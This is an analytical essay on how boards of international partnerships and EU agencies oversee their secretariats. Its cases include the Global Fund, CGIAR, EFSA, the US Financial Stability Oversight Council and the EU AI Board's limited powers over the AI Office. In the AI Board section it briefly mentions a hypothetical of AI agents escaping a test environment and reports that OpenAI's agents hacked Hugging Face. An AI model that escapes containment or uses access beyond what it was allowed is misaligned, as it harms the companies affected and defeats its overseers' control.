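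Some complaints had hardly changed since 2017. Members of the ethics and governance committee still described heavy paper loads and said three committees held the same discussions. The group that coordinates the committees was also concerned about unequal access to information and a weaker voice for implementers. Cuts could make this worse. A large donor can pay officials to read 800 pages, but a constituency of many poor countries may depend on the fund's support to prepare.

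The Global Fund's secretariat proposed shortening agendas, combining reports, leaving more issues to committees and replacing some physical meetings with virtual ones. These changes could free members to concentrate on important decisions. But they would also reduce the board's demands on the secretariat, and members would have to judge which reports they could safely do without. The paper acknowledges part of this problem and calls for open agenda-setting and clear reports from committees. One view in the ethics and governance committee was that the papers were already very good and members had a responsibility to engage with them.

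The fund's chief risk officer had warned that incremental adjustments would not be enough and structural change was necessary. At a retreat in February 2026, members considered whether the division between donors and implementers might need to change. The July paper nevertheless deferred the question of the board's composition.

The board had put off this question many times. A working group in 2002 made no recommendation because the existing arrangement was a delicate compromise. By 2016 no option had a clear majority, and a committee suggested returning to the question in 2019 or 2020. In early 2025 another committee deferred it until after the next fundraising round. Any four members of a group that expected to lose from a new structure could presumably block it. But members may also have kept the structure because it was working. The fund had just raised USD 12.6 billion, close to the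 12.9 billion it had raised for 2017 to 2019.

### A majority on every board at CGIAR

CGIAR's research centres are separate legal bodies, each with its own board and director general. In 2019 the partnership's funders and other leaders agreed to bring the centres closer together. They gave the members of a central System Board seats on the centres' boards, with about two thirds of the votes on each. As a result, a small group of people had the formal power to make almost any decision at twelve centres.

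Morrow Sodali's *CGIAR Unified Governance Review* (2023) found that this control was largely theoretical. Seven people could not prepare for the meetings of twelve boards, each held twice a year, in addition to their central duties. One was contracted for 30 days a year and worked 120. Some centre boards could not make decisions because too few shared members attended. To make the arrangement manageable, centres cut their board meetings from two or three days to two or three hours. Members of the shared audit committee complained that audit, risk and finance together got 20 or 30 minutes.

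The shared members also rarely used their majority. Most boards decided by consensus, and members felt loyal to each centre while they sat on its board, so even a two-thirds majority did not give them control.

This may have given managers some freedom. An executive told Morrow Sodali that the central personnel team could not find out the age and background of CGIAR's researchers, because directors general would not share their files. A member of the audit committee worried about successors with less experience of CGIAR: "If a Center wanted to hide something, they could very easily hide it." But directors general also had reason to complain, because a board without a quorum could not approve what they needed.

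The consultants were asked to assess how the management structure dealt with the boards, but not the structure itself. They found that the secretariat's reports to the audit committee needed to improve, and that the committee needed a way to track whether anyone acted on its advice. Yet the committee was the most popular part of the reform. Five of the ten statements with the highest scores in the survey were about its work, although its members were much less confident that oversight was adequate.

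Morrow Sodali conducted 64 interviews and received 145 survey responses, a response rate of 80 per cent, which is much higher than the surveys of EU agency boards achieved. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents thought the arrangement was not fit for purpose. However, average answers can hide sharp disagreements. When asked whether the System Board and the funders' council divided decisions efficiently and openly, respondents gave an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2, but council members averaged 0.45 and System Board members averaged −1.14.

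### Members who chose to oversee less

The Open Government Partnership encourages governments to become more transparent. Representatives of governments and civil society sit on its 22-member Steering Committee. The committee set up its own review in 2023. An external consultant carried out interviews and surveys, and ten committee members then wrote the recommendations. A former co-chair guided them and acted as a neutral party between the committee and the secretariat, called the Support Unit.

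The Open Government Partnership's *Governance Review Task Force Report* (2024), from a ten-member task force, proposes that the committee do more to win political support and raise money, and put less emphasis on overseeing the Support Unit. The unit would continue to draft the annual work plan, which the committee approves. It would also help a small group of committee members write the agenda.

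Members who want less oversight may be relying on a separate board of directors, which already approves the budget and hires, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive. The committee appoints those directors, so it can leave routine supervision to them. A less ordinary explanation is that these members have lost control without realising it. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, trusting the staff works only if they want roughly what the members want. The task force did not publish any test of whether they do.

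The three reviews differ in who asked for them and whom the reviewers heard from.

| Review | Who commissioned it | People asked | Finding about the secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2017 | Inspector General's audit plan, with the board's leaders as sponsors | Interviews and board surveys, no totals published | Produced too much paper and disputed how closely the board's leaders should oversee it |
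| Morrow Sodali on CGIAR, 2023 | The centres and the central organisation, through a joint committee | 145 survey responses and 64 interviews | Needed to report better to the audit committee |
| Open Government Partnership, 2024 | Its Steering Committee | Interviews and surveys, no totals published | No assessment of its performance, but a proposal to oversee it less |

### Who sets the questions

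Most of these reviewers did not flatter the people who hired them. The CGIAR bodies' consultants told them that their new model had failed, and the Global Fund's board leaders eventually asked for the publication of a report that criticised the board. The people who commission a review may influence its questions more than its answers. CGIAR's terms left out the composition of the funders' council and the selection of its members, and Morrow Sodali agreed the list of interviewees with the joint committee. The Open Government Partnership's task force could clarify the committee's relationship with the Support Unit but not change the unit's role.

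Evaluators are good at finding problems that leave a record, because they can count pages, absences and minutes per agenda item without relying on anyone's opinion of the secretariat. They can also find out whether two groups see the same relationship differently. But none of the three reviews compares a board's decisions with those that better-informed members would have made, so none can show whether the secretariat dominated.

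It is also hard to tell whether a reform worked. GAVI replaced its four boards with one in 2008, and Bezanson and Isenman report that evaluators found significant improvements two years later. But programmes often commission reviews when they are doing unusually badly. Suppose a board's performance varies by chance between 3 and 7 out of 10, and it commissions a review after a year at 3. The next year will probably be better even if the review changes nothing. GAVI's reform may well have helped, since having four boards with overlapping duties probably caused confusion, but a comparison with a similar partnership that kept its old structure would have made the evidence much stronger.

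CGIAR's centres could allow such a comparison. Most closed their boards' specialist committees to make room for the shared members, but six kept or later restored a committee on research programmes. Three of the fifteen centres did not sign the integration agreement with the others in February 2023. A researcher could compare how often the different boards sent a research plan back to the managers or changed its budget. The centres chose their own arrangements, so boards that were already more assertive may have been more likely to keep their committees. Minutes from before 2019 would help show whether those boards had always asked more questions.

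## Members who speak for a body compared with members chosen for expertise

A partnership that wants its board to control the secretariat can change the board's members as well as its procedures. The EU did this in 2022, when it replaced the expert members of its food safety authority's board with representatives of governments and other bodies.

### What each kind of member can do

The main advantage of mandated members is that they can commit the bodies that sent them. Suppose a board decides that seven ministries will each lend two inspectors to a joint programme. A representative who has consulted their ministry can promise the inspectors or warn the board that the ministry will refuse. Seven professors might design a better inspection scheme, but they couldn't supply the inspectors. Mandated members can also ask their ministry's lawyers or auditors for help with papers they don't understand.

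National bodies may also accept a decision more readily when their own people helped to make it. Pérez-Durán and Bravo-Laguna's *Representative bureaucracy in European Union agencies* cites Groenleer's argument that the European Medicines Agency won the support of potential critics by giving national governments seats on its board and scientific committees. National governments originally had no seats on the board of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and they were more inclined to question its scientific opinions. The two agencies differ in other ways too, so the seats may not fully explain the governments' different responses.

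The case for expert members is that they can question a technical paper on its merits and have no employer to protect. In the Danske Bank case, a retired bank examiner would have had less to fear from the precedent than the national supervisors who voted.

The two kinds of member have different weaknesses in dealing with a secretariat. Members who speak for a body often lack time or knowledge, and some arrive with instructions that their ministry wrote before it heard the arguments. If the secretariat changes a proposal on the morning of the meeting, they must guess what the ministry would want. An expert can respond at once, but has no ministry that could withhold money or staff if the secretariat ignores the objection.

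Experts also have less material reason than a ministry to check the papers, because they get no share of any saving. Any checking depends on professional pride, reputation or a sense of duty. If the office that the experts oversee also chooses them, it can pick people who agree with it, or decline to reappoint those who don't.

### Facts that only one member knows

An expert helps a board only if the other members hear what the expert knows and use it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", problems in which the best option looks worse to each member because each knows only some of the facts in its favour.

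Suppose the secretariat of the seven-ministry board writes a paper that lists four advantages of plan A. Plan B has seven advantages, but each ministry knows only one, and no two know the same one. Every ministry counts four advantages for A and one for B, so all seven prefer A. If they pooled their knowledge, they would count seven for B.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students read about three candidates for student president and then chose one together. When every student had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers spread that candidate's good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did. Discussion could have corrected the mistake, but it mostly confirmed the preferences members had brought.

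Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. The chance that somebody mentions it is then 30 per cent if only one member knows it, but 92 per cent (1 − 0.7⁷) if all seven members do.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had full information. Groups decided better when they discussed more of the facts that only some members knew. But people discount facts that count against the option they already prefer, and one set of experiments suggests that almost half of all groups would miss the best option even if they shared everything they knew.

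On a multi-party board, the facts all members share are mostly those in the secretariat's paper. If members mainly discuss shared facts, they will tend to see the subject as the secretariat does, even if staff wrote the paper in good faith. This is an inference, because the students had no secretariat. A researcher could test it by giving every member the same staff paper and giving each member one private fact that counts against the paper's recommendation.

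Groups use their members' knowledge better when everyone knows who is expert in what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange during Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum had groups of three students solve a murder mystery. Each student had extra clues about one suspect. When the researchers told the whole group who knew most about which suspect, the students discussed more of the extra clues and were more likely to name the murderer. Telling students privately about their own expertise helped much less. A chair could do the same by announcing at the start that one member knows the accounts and another knows the law. This would work for mandated members as well as independent ones.

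Assigning someone to argue against the proposal may help too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict. That conflict could make a decision harder to carry out, especially on a board whose members must do so together.

### Bargaining for someone else

Members of a hidden-profile group usually want the same thing, but representatives of different bodies often don't, and they may withhold facts on purpose. Suppose two ministries must settle the timetable and location of a project. The timetable is worth 8 points to the first ministry and 2 to the second, and the location is worth 2 to the first and 8 to the second. Each gets 5 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. To find that trade, they have to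 reveal which issue they care about more.

Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979), in *Looking Tough*, had pairs of people bargain over a problem that allowed such trades. Negotiators whose constituents could watch them used more pressure tactics, and the two sides together got less out of the deal. They presumably wanted to look strong to the people they represented, which is hard to do while admitting that you could give way.

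In *Accountability to Constituents*, Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) found an exception. Being accountable to constituents led to worse joint results when negotiators did not expect to cooperate with the other side in future, but to better results when they did. Board members meet again every few months, so a mandate may do less harm on a board than in a single negotiation, and might even help.

Negotiating under observation could also strengthen the secretariat. Representatives who don't want to show flexibility in front of each other may show it only to staff, who can then broker the deal that the staff prefer. Expert members have less need for a go-between, since nobody at home will blame them for changing their minds. But they can't make a deal that requires a ministry to give something up.

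### How far student groups resemble boards

Students in these experiments typically meet once, briefly, to work on a problem with a correct answer. Board members have weeks to think, can call each other before the meeting and can postpone a decision until someone finds out more. They may also know from experience which colleague to ask about what. These advantages should make them better than students at bringing out facts scattered among the members.

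But a student rarely has a reason to hide a clue, whereas a ministry may want to hide the weaknesses of a programme it runs. The students' materials also fit on a few pages, while a board member may receive several hundred. So boards could do better or worse than student groups, depending on how well members know each other and how far their interests conflict.

Professional training doesn't remove the bias towards discussing what everyone already knows. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) studied hospital teams made up of a senior trainee doctor, a junior one and a medical student. Facts that all three knew came up earlier and more often than facts that only one knew. The senior trainees repeated more information than the others, and increasingly repeated the unshared facts as the discussion went on, so a good chair may be able to reduce the bias.

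Boards therefore probably tend to neglect unshared facts too, but the figure of eight times is a poor guide to how strongly. The experiments vary which facts members hold and whom they answer to, and both change when a real board changes its membership. They don't compare mandated members with expert members.

### The food safety authority changes its board

EFSA advises the EU on risks in food and animal feed, such as pesticide residues. Until June 2022 its board consisted of 14 members whom the EU's Council appointed individually and a representative of the European Commission. When seven members' terms ended in 2018, the Council chose from a list that the Commission had submitted (Council of the European Union, 2018). The Commission, one of the main users of EFSA's advice, therefore helped decide who would oversee EFSA.

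These members served in a personal capacity, but most people with relevant knowledge work for an organisation. The trade magazine Perfumer & Flavorist listed seven appointees, including an official from Italy's health ministry, a woman from the British consumer group Which? and a man from the German food industry's federation. Another, Bernhard Url from Austria's food safety agency, later became EFSA's executive director. In EU Reporter's *European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, the Green politician José Bové called a later set of nominations from the food industry a worrying signal about EFSA's independence. His complaint shows that personal appointment had not convinced everyone of the board's independence, though it doesn't show that any member favoured the industry.

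The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) gives two main reasons for replacing this board. One was to bring EFSA into line with other EU agencies, and the other was to involve member states more, because a small number of them supplied over two thirds of the experts on EFSA's scientific panels. The proposal also followed a public controversy over how EFSA had assessed the weedkiller glyphosate, although the controversy concerned EFSA's science more than its board.

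The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It argued from other agencies' experience that boards of national representatives supervise efficiently. That is hard to reconcile with the weaknesses Busuioc found in how such boards held directors to account. The Commission also expected EFSA's science to remain independent, because the board deals mainly with administration and money. If so, the board had less need for scientists than EFSA's scientific work might suggest.

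EFSA (2022) describes the old and new boards as follows.

| Members | Until June 2022 | From July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Individually appointed experts | 14 | 0 |
| Representatives of member states | 0 | 27 |
| European Commission | 1 | 2 |
| European Parliament | 0 | 2 |
| Civil society and the food chain | 0 | 4 |
| Non-voting: Norway, Iceland and the EFTA Surveillance Authority | not listed | 3 |

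The four members for civil society and the food chain come from consumer, environmental, farming and industry organisations. Most decisions need a majority of the 35 voting members, so any 18 of the 27 member states can carry them without other support. The Commission supported the change, but in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), it regretted the number of seats for the Parliament and said that other agencies should not treat this as a precedent.

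A larger board can partly make up for its members' lack of expertise. If each of 35 representatives independently has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a mistake in a paper, and each of 15 experts has a 20 per cent chance, the two boards are about equally likely to catch it (97.5 and 96.5 per cent). But if only a toxicologist could spot the mistake, adding 20 people who aren't toxicologists won't help.

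The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) describes the new members as representatives who should nevertheless "act independently in the public interest". They must also have experience in food law and policy. It is unclear what members should do if a ministry's instructions conflict with their own view of the public interest. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, announced that its director general would represent consumers on the board, so at least some members apparently see themselves as speaking for a group.

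### What changed at EFSA

Minutes from before and after the reform allow a rough comparison. EFSA (2018) records a meeting of the expert board attended by 14 of its 15 members and 15 staff. The board had less than five hours for 19 agenda items, an average of 15 minutes each. It adopted three items, including an opinion on the accounts, and noted ten reports and presentations.

One member noticed that figures in the performance report did not match the targets in EFSA's work programme. Staff explained that they had revised the targets after agreeing a new plan for pesticides with the Commission, and accepted that the report should have made this clearer. Expert members are supposed to provide this kind of check, although an attentive civil servant could have made it too. The board also told staff to use fewer acronyms, so even members with relevant expertise apparently found the papers hard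 to follow.

The board of representatives did similar work in March 2026. It adopted the annual report, its audit committee's assessment of that report, a budget change to include bank interest and an updated list of partner organisations (EFSA, 2026). It also noted presentations by the Commission and EFSA. The change of members doesn't seem to have affected the board's routine business, but two sets of minutes can't show whether members questioned staff more or less closely.

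At least one person has served on both boards. Aivars Bērziņš sat on the expert board in 2018 and later chaired the board of representatives, according to EFSA's minutes of December 2025 (2026). He presumably brought the same knowledge to both roles, though his obligations may have changed when he became a representative.

Representatives can also leave in the middle of a term. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 11 March 2025* (2025) appointed new ones for Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands, and its *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1120 of 26 May 2025* (2025) did so for Ireland and Spain. Five countries therefore changed representatives within three months, when the board's four-year term had about a year left. Newcomers depend more on the secretariat to explain past decisions. The expert board had a similar problem in 2018, when seven of its 14 terms ended on the same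 day, although members could be reappointed.

The reform left staff with considerable control over who does EFSA's scientific work. Under the rules that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the executive director draws up a list of suitable candidates for the scientific panels, with at least twice as many names as there are posts. The board appoints members from this list, so it has a real choice but can't appoint anyone the director left out. The Commission saw the director's role as a safeguard for the panels' independence. It may well be one, since a board of 27 governments might otherwise divide the posts between countries.

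EFSA says its board, like those of other agencies, can appoint and dismiss the executive director. The board had to find a new director during its first term, and Nikolaus Kriz took up the position in September 2025. A dispute between members and staff over that choice would be more informative than routine reports.

The secretariat's legal staff also wrote the summary of the board's first term, EFSA's *Management Board mandate 2022-2026* (2026), which highlights the strategies and policies the board adopted and its revisions to governance rules. But a board can adopt many documents without changing any of them, so it would be more informative to know how often the board chose a panel candidate whom the director had not favoured.

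The law required the Commission to evaluate EFSA by 28 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches evaluation of EFSA's mandate*. Even a thorough evaluation could not easily isolate the effect of the new board, because the same law also changed how EFSA publishes data and checks industry studies. A second board of representatives took office on 1 July 2026 and will serve until June 2030, which gives researchers more time to study the new arrangement.

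### An insurance expert on a council of regulators

A board can also mix the two kinds of member. The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010 to watch for risks to the whole financial system. Nine of its ten voting members head federal bodies, such as the central bank and the securities regulator. The tenth is an independent member with insurance expertise, whom the president appoints for six years with the Senate's consent. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and the Treasury houses its secretariat. The agency heads lead the bodies they speak for, so they are not mandated members in the strict sense, but each represents an agency's interests and can draw on its staff.

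The council can designate a large insurer for supervision by the Federal Reserve, the central bank, if the insurer's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. With all ten seats filled, this takes seven votes, including the chair's. Roy Woodall, a former state insurance commissioner, held the expert seat when the council considered the insurers Prudential and MetLife.

The council designated Prudential in September 2013 by seven votes to two, and one fewer vote in favour would have blocked the designation. Woodall and the acting head of the housing finance agency dissented. Woodall argued that the council's analysis relied on scenarios that made no sense to anyone who understood insurance and its regulation. In December 2014 the council designated MetLife by nine votes to one, and Woodall cast the only vote against.

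The law had publicly identified Woodall as the insurance expert, a practice the murder mystery experiment supports. His colleagues knew what he thought and why, but still voted against him. Identifying an expert can bring out what the expert knows, but the other members may not accept it.

The members may have been right not to accept Woodall's objections. The insurance group AIG had needed a huge government rescue in 2008, so regulators had reason to doubt assurances that insurers are safe. A specialist can also come to share an industry's confidence in itself. On the other hand, most of the members were not insurance specialists. If they relied on the same staff analysis, the nine votes were not independent judgements. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the members weighed Woodall's objections and disagreed, or trusted the staff because they could not judge the dispute themselves.

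MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, overturned its designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance without explaining why. The guidance had indicated that the council would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the council had assumed that MetLife was already in distress. It had also failed to estimate the losses that MetLife's distress would cause others, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

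Some of this resembles Woodall's criticism of unrealistic scenarios. But Collyer reviewed the council's reasoning and procedure, not whether MetLife's failure would endanger the financial system, so her ruling doesn't prove that Woodall was right about the risk. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, and the council removed Prudential's designation that October. By then a new administration with different views on regulation was in office, so these later decisions are little evidence of who was right in 2013 and 2014.

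Woodall's dissents still gave Congress, the companies and the public informed criticism of the council's analysis from someone who had taken part in the process. A board that recorded only its consensus would have hidden this disagreement.

### Careers and opinions

If members' backgrounds strongly shaped their views, a partnership could predict a board's behaviour from its members' CVs. Jordana, Pérez-Durán and Triviño-Salazar (2018), in *European transboundary crises and EU agencies*, tested part of this idea by surveying board members of EU agencies about how well their agency would handle cross-border crises, such as disease outbreaks, and comparing the answers with members' education and careers. They received 162 responses, a response rate of 18.8 per cent.

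Members with a doctorate did not rate their agencies clearly higher or lower than other members. Members whose public-sector experience was only national had less confidence in their agency's ability to coordinate a response. If half of the other members gave a certain rating or higher, about 30 per cent of this group would. However, the margin of error includes no difference, and the statistical model explains very little of the variation between members.

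Jordana and colleagues suggest that working in EU institutions may change how people see the agencies, but people who already trust EU institutions may also be more likely to work for them. Only 12 respondents had worked at EU level, so comparisons with them are especially unreliable. Three of the 12 (25 per cent) thought the Council was important to an agency's decisions in a crisis, compared with 65 per cent of those with national experience.

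Board members who represent governments can be as well qualified as members chosen for their expertise. Pérez-Durán and Bravo-Laguna collected the backgrounds of 122 board members who served at seven agencies between 2010 and 2016, when EFSA still had its expert board. Nineteen of the 34 EFSA members they examined (56 per cent) had a doctorate, compared with seven of the 12 (58 per cent) at the disease prevention agency, whose board includes national representatives. But a doctorate is a crude measure of whether someone can question a budget or a risk assessment, and 12 people are a small sample.

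Pérez-Durán and Bravo-Laguna also found that 78 per cent of the board members had worked in the national public sector. Mandated and expert members therefore differ less in what they know than in whom they answer to and who can remove them. Neither study measured how members voted, so people with different careers may still give similar answers in a survey but act differently on a board.

### Which tasks suit which members

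Members who speak for a body are well suited to decisions that the participating bodies must carry out or pay for. A joint budget, a common inspection programme or a rule that every regulator must enforce will achieve little if those bodies have not agreed to it. Such members are also well suited to appointing and dismissing the head of the secretariat, who will find it harder to ignore the ministries that fund the programme than to ignore individual experts.

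Expert members suit questions that depend on evidence, such as whether a risk model is sound or a programme works. They are also a better choice when a board must judge one of its own members, as in the Danske Bank case.

Supervising the secretariat requires both kinds of member. On a mixed board, experts can understand the papers well enough to find a problem, and mandated members can make staff fix it, provided that they listen to the experts. A single expert is in a weak position, as Woodall was. Two or three experts with different backgrounds could check each other's reasoning, and the other members would find it harder to dismiss their objections as one person's view.

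EFSA puts representatives on its board and scientists on its panels, and the EU uses a similar division for AI. This protects scientific judgements from national bargaining, but the representatives may then depend on staff to explain what the scientists' work means for the budget. CGAP's specialists, by contrast, sat on the executive committee that guided its strategy, so they could raise problems before staff settled on a plan.

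How experts are chosen matters as much as how many there are. If the secretariat draws up the shortlist, it can leave out its best-informed critics without publicly rejecting anyone. Members could avoid this by finding candidates themselves, but a board of ministries might then choose experts who won't embarrass a ministry. If terms were long and non-renewable, experts would at least not have to please anyone to be reappointed.

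## Boards and panels that oversee or advise on frontier AI

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, governments send representatives to the European Artificial Intelligence Board (the AI Board), and scientists sit on a separate panel. The European Commission's AI Office is the secretariat for both. It also enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable of these models.

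The boards of EU agencies adopt their agency's budget and can dismiss its director, but the AI Board has neither power over the AI Office. It mainly gives advice, so its members could write its opinions entirely themselves and still have little effect on what the Office does.

### Equal seats and a secretariat inside the Commission

Under Article 65 of the EU AI Act, each of the 27 member states designates one representative to the European Artificial Intelligence Board for three years, renewable once. These mandated members must have enough authority at home to coordinate the national bodies that apply the Act. One of them chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, convenes meetings when the chair asks and prepares the agenda. Its staff work for the Commission, whereas the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board takes instructions only from that board's chair.

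In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which was meant to make the law simpler to apply. The amendments left the Board's structure of seats, chair and secretariat unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*, a copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

In a recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council ask the Board to adopt recommendations on "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. This gives members more work but no more control over the Office.

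### What the Board can and cannot check

Article 66 allows the Board to share expertise between countries, help national authorities apply the Act consistently and issue opinions on its own initiative. But only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers, which took effect in August 2026, include fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

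| Step in a case against a model's developer | Who decides | What the Board can do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a warning from the scientific panel | Commission, through the AI Office | Receive notice first |
| Demand documents from the company | Commission | Receive information |
| Test the model | AI Office | Give its view beforehand |
| Order changes or withdraw the model from the market | Commission | Receive information |
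| Fine the company | Commission | Receive information |

Board members cannot start or stop a test. The Act doesn't let the Board question a company or inspect the Office's files, and it has no vote on the Office's budget or staff.

Suppose a company claims to have fixed a fault that let its AI agents escape from a test environment. The Office can demand the evidence and run its own tests on the model. A member of the Board can ask the Office whether the fix worked, but must rely on the answer unless a national cybersecurity agency knows more.

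The Office may also depend on what the company tells it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argued that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. If they are right, Board members rely on an Office that itself relies on companies, and it could mislead them unintentionally.

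The Board has a stronger role in codes of practice, which give companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), the Act makes the Office and the Board jointly responsible for ensuring that the code for general-purpose models covers at least the legal obligations. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote that code, which was due by 2 May 2025 but did not appear until July.

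The European Commission then found the code adequate and noted that the Board would issue its own assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The Commission says that it and the Board jointly confirmed the code's adequacy on 1 August 2025, one day before the obligations took effect.

A refusal at that point would have left companies without an approved code when the rules began to apply. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, members accept more when the alternative is worse, so the late date probably made it harder for the Board to refuse. The members may also have liked the code. They had seen earlier drafts, and in March 2025 they welcomed the changes in the third.

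Governments also have power outside the Board. They vote in a separate committee on some of the Commission's detailed rules under the Act, including those that set up the scientific panel. Together with the Parliament, they can also change the Act, as they did in the Omnibus. These powers give the Office reason to listen to governments even when the Board's opinion isn't binding. A representative who stays silent at the Board may be leaving the argument to a colleague in the committee or in negotiations over changes to the Act.

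### The agenda and the cost of silence

The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted the rules of procedure that applied to its meetings up to November 2026. Under these rules, the Office drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair. If three member states request an item and give reasons, the Office "should" add it. Members adopt the agenda at the start of the meeting and can change it then. The Office therefore can't keep a subject off the agenda for long if members insist on discussing it, so it has less control over the agenda than the agenda setter in the formal models.

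The Office must send papers at least seven days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases if the chair agrees. In that time, a national representative may need to consult a digital ministry, a justice ministry and several regulators. Participants must pay for their own travel except in special cases, and the Office can limit each country's delegation to two people at an in-person meeting.

Any member can demand a formal vote, which needs a majority of all members (14 of 27). The chair and the Office can also propose a written vote, in which members have at least five working days to respond and silence counts as agreement.

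Suppose eight governments support a draft opinion, six oppose it and 13 have no view. If the 13 abstain at a meeting, the draft gets eight votes and fails. If they don't respond to a written vote, they are counted as supporters, so the draft gets 21 votes and passes. A majority of members can stop a written vote and ask for a meeting, but at least eight of the 13 would have to join the six opponents.

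The rules allow this, but the Board is not known to have done it. Its members usually aim for consensus, which the chair can record at a meeting if nobody objects. Silence can therefore count as agreement at meetings too, but a member who changes their mind after hearing a colleague's objection can at least respond.

The Board's sub-groups may matter more than its votes. The Office chairs and staffs them and proposes their terms of reference, which the Board adopts. Members can elect a co-chair. Much of what the Board endorses comes from these groups, including a set of answers on how the AI Act and the rules for medical devices apply together. National officials sit on the sub-groups and may write much of the text, and the German chancelleries showed that holding the chair does not by itself guarantee control. But an official who doesn't follow a sub-group's work will first see its paper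 after the main disputes are settled.

### Who attends

All 27 member states sent someone to the meeting of 10 September 2024. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) consists mostly of ministries and government agencies for digital or economic affairs. Spain's AI Supervision Agency was the only body whose name identified it as an AI regulator. Austria's delegation included someone from the University of Graz, and the cybersecurity authorities of Cyprus and Italy also took part. Seventeen states each sent people from only one organisation.

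More than a year after the August 2025 deadline, many governments still had not finished appointing the national authorities that supervise AI, so the shortage of regulators isn't surprising. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Ευρώπη* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not designated an authority. Ten other governments had made only provisional decisions that needed formal approval.

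Each of those 16 countries has the same vote as each of the other 11, but its representative may have fewer specialists to consult. National authorities mainly supervise AI products and services, not the general-purpose models that the Office oversees, so even a well-staffed authority may have little experience of testing a frontier model. A country can have relevant expertise elsewhere, such as in a cybersecurity agency or a university. The attendance lists don't show how many people each representative can ask to read a paper before a meeting.

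### Who presents

The Commission or its AI Office gave the opening presentation on all six subjects in the minutes of the AI Board's meeting of 24 March 2025 (European Commission, *AI Board meeting*, 2025). A Commission vice-president presented the Commission's strategy. The other presentations covered a survey of national plans, progress on guidelines and codes, recent advances in AI, a plan to help companies comply, and the work of the sub-groups. Members then commented. The only proposal a member presented was to review the Board's own rules.

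Member states have had a larger role at other meetings. The European Commission reports that in December 2024 Austria and Norway talked about AI literacy, and Malta, Finland and Slovenia described how they planned to organise supervision. At the Board's tenth meeting, in November 2026, members again described their national experience.

Governments mostly present what they do at home, and the Commission presents EU policy. This division is natural because each side knows its own work best, but members have the least information of their own about frontier models. Reporter.gr's *Βρυξέλλες* describes a draft agenda for the September 2026 meeting, obtained by Politico, in which the Commission would give both the policy updates and a technical briefing on recent AI incidents. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Watcher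 Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) confirms that members also discussed the Commission's enforcement work at the meeting.

The Commission is a natural choice to brief governments on these incidents, since it can demand information from the companies. But it was also the enforcer, and the members might want to question its response. If the Office had been slow to act, its own briefing would have been unlikely to reveal that.

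On 16 November 2026 the Office also briefed the AI Act's advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Board discussed the same subjects two days later. If the Board, forum and scientific panel all depend on one source, they may share its errors and wrongly treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Direct contact between these bodies reduces that risk. The Board's chair spoke to the forum, as did the panel's chair and vice-chair. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a co-chair of the forum also spoke at the Board's November meeting. Members would benefit most if such guests also told them where the panel or forum disagreed with the Office.

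### Whether members changed anything

At the March 2025 meeting, several members asked the Commission to consult member states more and give them longer to respond. The Office scheduled two online briefings for April, one on a draft that the experts were still revising and the other on guidelines that the Commission had already published in February, about banned uses of AI and the definition of an AI system. The minutes don't mention giving member states more time to respond.

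A year later, the experts writing a code on how to label AI-generated content presented their second draft to the Board. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) says member states contributed to the draft through the Board, alongside hundreds of other participants. This is the strongest sign that the Board affected a draft, but it isn't clear what governments asked for or whether anyone else had asked for the same thing. The Board reviewed the final version in June, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

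Members had more visible success with their own rules. After one representative proposed the review in March 2025, the Board created a sub-group for it by consensus. It was supposed to decide by January 2026 how to choose a chair, a role that had rotated between countries every six months. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026* that governments couldn't agree in time. The rotation continued with Cyprus and Ireland.

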